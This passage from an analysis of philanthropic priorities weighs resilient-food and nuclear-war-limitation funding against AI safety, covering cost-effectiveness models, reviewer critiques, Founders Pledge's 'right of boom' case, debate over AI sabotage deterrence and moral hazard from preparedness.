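| Loss of industry, Sandberg | $12.5 million to $1 billion | $20 million to $12.5 billion | 50%, then 99% |

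For foods, AI safety came out ahead only when three to five of the most important inputs took pessimistic values at once. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that these percentages reflect only the uncertainty within the models, and that their overall confidence is significantly lower because the long-run future is hard to predict.

### Reviews of the food model

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. All three thought the subject very relevant to global priorities.

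Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, was the harshest critic. He wanted resilient foods compared with doing nothing instead of with AI safety, because a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a poor case for AI research. He also noted that the survey had only eight responses, two of them from the paper's authors, and that the paper did not discount future costs or benefits. He called the claim that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war "prima facie absurd". He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone.

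Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. They agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. But their survey version covered only nuclear wars started by mistake between the United States and Russia, so it left out deliberate attacks and any war with China. They also said that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs before he gave his own.

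Bates's argument about cost is stronger. A few pilot plants and government plans might well cost $86 million, but building the greenhouses and factories after a war, with damaged ports and frightened governments, would take far more than plans. The survey is also too small to support the 42% figure, which strongly affects the result.

An outside estimate is much less favorable. *Speedrun: Demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* puts the cost of lowering existential risk through resilient food pilots at about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central figure is more than five times the top of the survey version's range. It would meet the threshold of $500 million per basis point that some researchers have used, but it is almost 50 times NunoSempere's threshold of $5.4 million. Whether a funder judges resilient foods cost-effective can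 therefore depend more on the threshold than on the foods themselves.

### Rival causes and old inputs

For a funder interested in both risks, the main problem with these models is that they treat the two causes as competing alternatives. In the terms of the first rule, they compare b_N with B_A and leave out b_A. Resilient foods could also save lives after an AI-designed crop disease, and preparing for a loss of electricity could make it safer to shut down networks to stop an escaped AI. Including these benefits would make resilience look somewhat better.

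Another reviewer, Anca Hanea, asked whether hidden factors might affect both halves of the food model. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that many did, such as AI in nuclear command systems and the destruction of chip factories in a nuclear war. They had assumed the two halves were independent to keep the model simple.

The AI inputs are also badly out of date. The food paper's example of advanced AI is GPT-3, from 2020, and the AI risk estimate covers a hundred years. Denkenberger and colleagues noted that resilient foods would stop being useful sooner if human-level AI arrived, because the AI would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology for surviving a bad harvest. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years should therefore assume the foods have less time to be useful.

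The effect can be large. In the survey version, the last dollar of a $100 million food program was on average 6 times as cost-effective as AI safety, and in Sandberg's version it was 3 times as cost-effective. If preparation stays useful for only five years and AI risk is twice as high as the models assume, the ratios fall to about 0.75 and 0.1, so AI safety is more cost-effective in both.

Defenders of the models can reply that other changes favor resilience. Nuclear risk has risen since the war in Ukraine began, and far more money is going into AI safety, so the most valuable projects there may already have funding. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of another dollar falls in proportion to the total already spent. If that total were $12 billion instead of $3 billion, the ratios would rise again, to 3 in the survey version, which would favor food, and 0.4 in Sandberg's, which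 would favor AI safety. A model whose result changes this easily can't settle which cause should get the next dollar, but it helps people identify the assumptions they disagree about.

### Founders Pledge's case for limiting nuclear wars

Ruhl (2023) takes a different approach in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Founders Pledge's guide for donors. He argues that nobody knows which nuclear projects work best, and that detailed models can't remove this uncertainty. He therefore looks for features that should make a project valuable despite the uncertainty. One is the size of the war it could prevent or limit, since the largest wars do disproportionate damage. Another is whether other funders have neglected it.

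Both features led Ruhl to interventions that begin after the first nuclear explosion, which he calls "right of boom". These include keeping a small nuclear war from growing, ending the war, and feeding the survivors. Ruhl searched a database of grants and found that such work received at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues. One expert he interviewed thought even that estimate was too high. Total philanthropic spending on nuclear issues was already small, at about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from the field, according to Founders Pledge's summary of the guide.

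Ruhl thinks funders have avoided this work partly for bad reasons. People on the political left may worry that studying how to control a nuclear war helps justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. He recommends including the work in a mixed portfolio, as a backup in case efforts to prevent a war fail. His top recommendation was a research project on deterrence between the United States, Russia and China, which he thought could make a real difference with $1 million to $10 million a year.

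He also wants donors to influence government budgets. In the early 1990s, foundations spent perhaps $10 million on work that helped persuade Congress to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and the government later spent over $5 billion. Even if the foundations deserve only 10% of the credit, each dollar they spent led to about $50 of public spending. But this is one of the field's great successes, so a typical grant will achieve much less.

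A commenter on *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, an earlier version of the argument, objected that Ruhl had counted only past spending. The commenter argued that governments would spend enormous sums on limiting a nuclear war once it began, so the work might be less neglected than it looks. That is true of repairs and emergency food, but governments couldn't do years of research in the first hour of a war, however much they spent. The objection therefore weakens the case for funding things governments could do quickly afterwards, but it hardly affects the case for studying how to stop a war from spreading.

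Given the same uncertainty, other donors advise anyone who aims to prevent human extinction or improve the long-term future to fund AI safety. They recommend nuclear work only to funders who have already decided to stay in that field. The disagreement is mostly about how likely a nuclear war is to ruin humanity's long-term future. If the chance is 42%, nuclear work can compete with AI safety. If survivors would eventually rebuild after almost any nuclear war, nuclear work probably can't compete unless the funder puts much more weight on people alive today.

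The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ruhl mainly explains how to spend nuclear money well, while his opponents discuss where unrestricted money should go. A donor could accept both by giving unrestricted money to AI safety and urging nuclear foundations to follow Ruhl's guide. But the argument about serving both causes gives little support to work on limiting nuclear wars. Such work would reduce the damage from a nuclear war that AI started, but do almost nothing about other AI catastrophes.

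### When helping one cause harms the other

Some proposals would reduce AI risk but make nuclear war more likely. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that countries could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. A country that saw a rival getting dangerously close could secretly sabotage the rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

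IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, so it sabotages the American project, and the United States backs down "rather than risk WW3". The deterrent therefore depends partly on the risk of a world war. If the United States didn't back down, an attack on data centers could lead to the kind of war that nuclear specialists are trying to prevent.

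Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that AI development has no clear red line, that rivals can see little of each other's progress, and that it is hard to tell who carried out an act of sabotage. A government might attack a harmless project, miss a dangerous one, or blame an ordinary software failure on its rival and retaliate.

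Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would accept a rival turning an AI lead into a permanent advantage. If so, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. The original proposal included building data centers far from cities, letting rivals see more of what happens inside them, and agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate.

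This reply is convincing about the safeguards but not about the threats. Building data centers far from cities would reduce deaths in an attack, and greater openness could prevent an attack based on a false suspicion. Even someone who thinks the overall strategy is a mistake can accept that both would help with nuclear and AI risk. But encouraging a government to threaten strikes it would not otherwise have considered would clearly increase the risk of war, which is a good reason not to do it when so little is known about the benefit. If such threats lowered AI risk by 0.5 percentage points and raised nuclear risk by 0.3, the total would still fall, but nobody has evidence for numbers like these.

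Preparedness can create a subtler conflict by encouraging people to take risks. Leaders who believe their country could feed itself through a nuclear winter may be less afraid of war. Similarly, an AI company might release a risky system sooner if it expected the public to cope with an emergency shutdown.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate the nuclear effect. In the 1980s, research on nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold, and the superpowers cut their arsenals by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Mikhail Gorbachev said the research was one of his reasons. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the cuts reduced the potential damage by perhaps 10%, and conclude that leaders respond only weakly to news about how many people a nuclear war would kill. On this basis, they estimate that leaders' knowledge of a food plan would cancel about 1%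 of its benefit. The two versions of their model use 4% and 0.4%.

The estimate rests on a single episode, and it measures the size of arsenals, although how leaders behave in a crisis matters more. But there is a lot of room for error. If preparation prevented 30% of the total harm from a nuclear war, it would do more harm than good only if it made war at least 43% more likely, because 1.43 × 0.70 is about 1. It is hard to believe that grain stores and seaweed farms would have that large an effect. The margin is smaller for a program that prevents only 5% of the harm, which would do more harm than good if it made war a little over 5% more likely.

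Ruhl adds that not every war starts with leaders weighing the costs, and fear of famine would not prevent one that began with an accident. He also suggests that civil defense could discourage an attack by making its results less certain. Denkenberger and colleagues thought that preparing for a loss of electricity could make one either more or less likely. Terrorists who wanted to destroy civilization might give up if they knew it could survive, but power companies might spend less on protecting the grid. They therefore set the average effect at zero.

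The danger may be greater with AI, because companies choose when to release a system and can profit from taking risks. A government could limit this danger by making developers pay for part of the food and backup power a shutdown would require, with larger payments for riskier systems.
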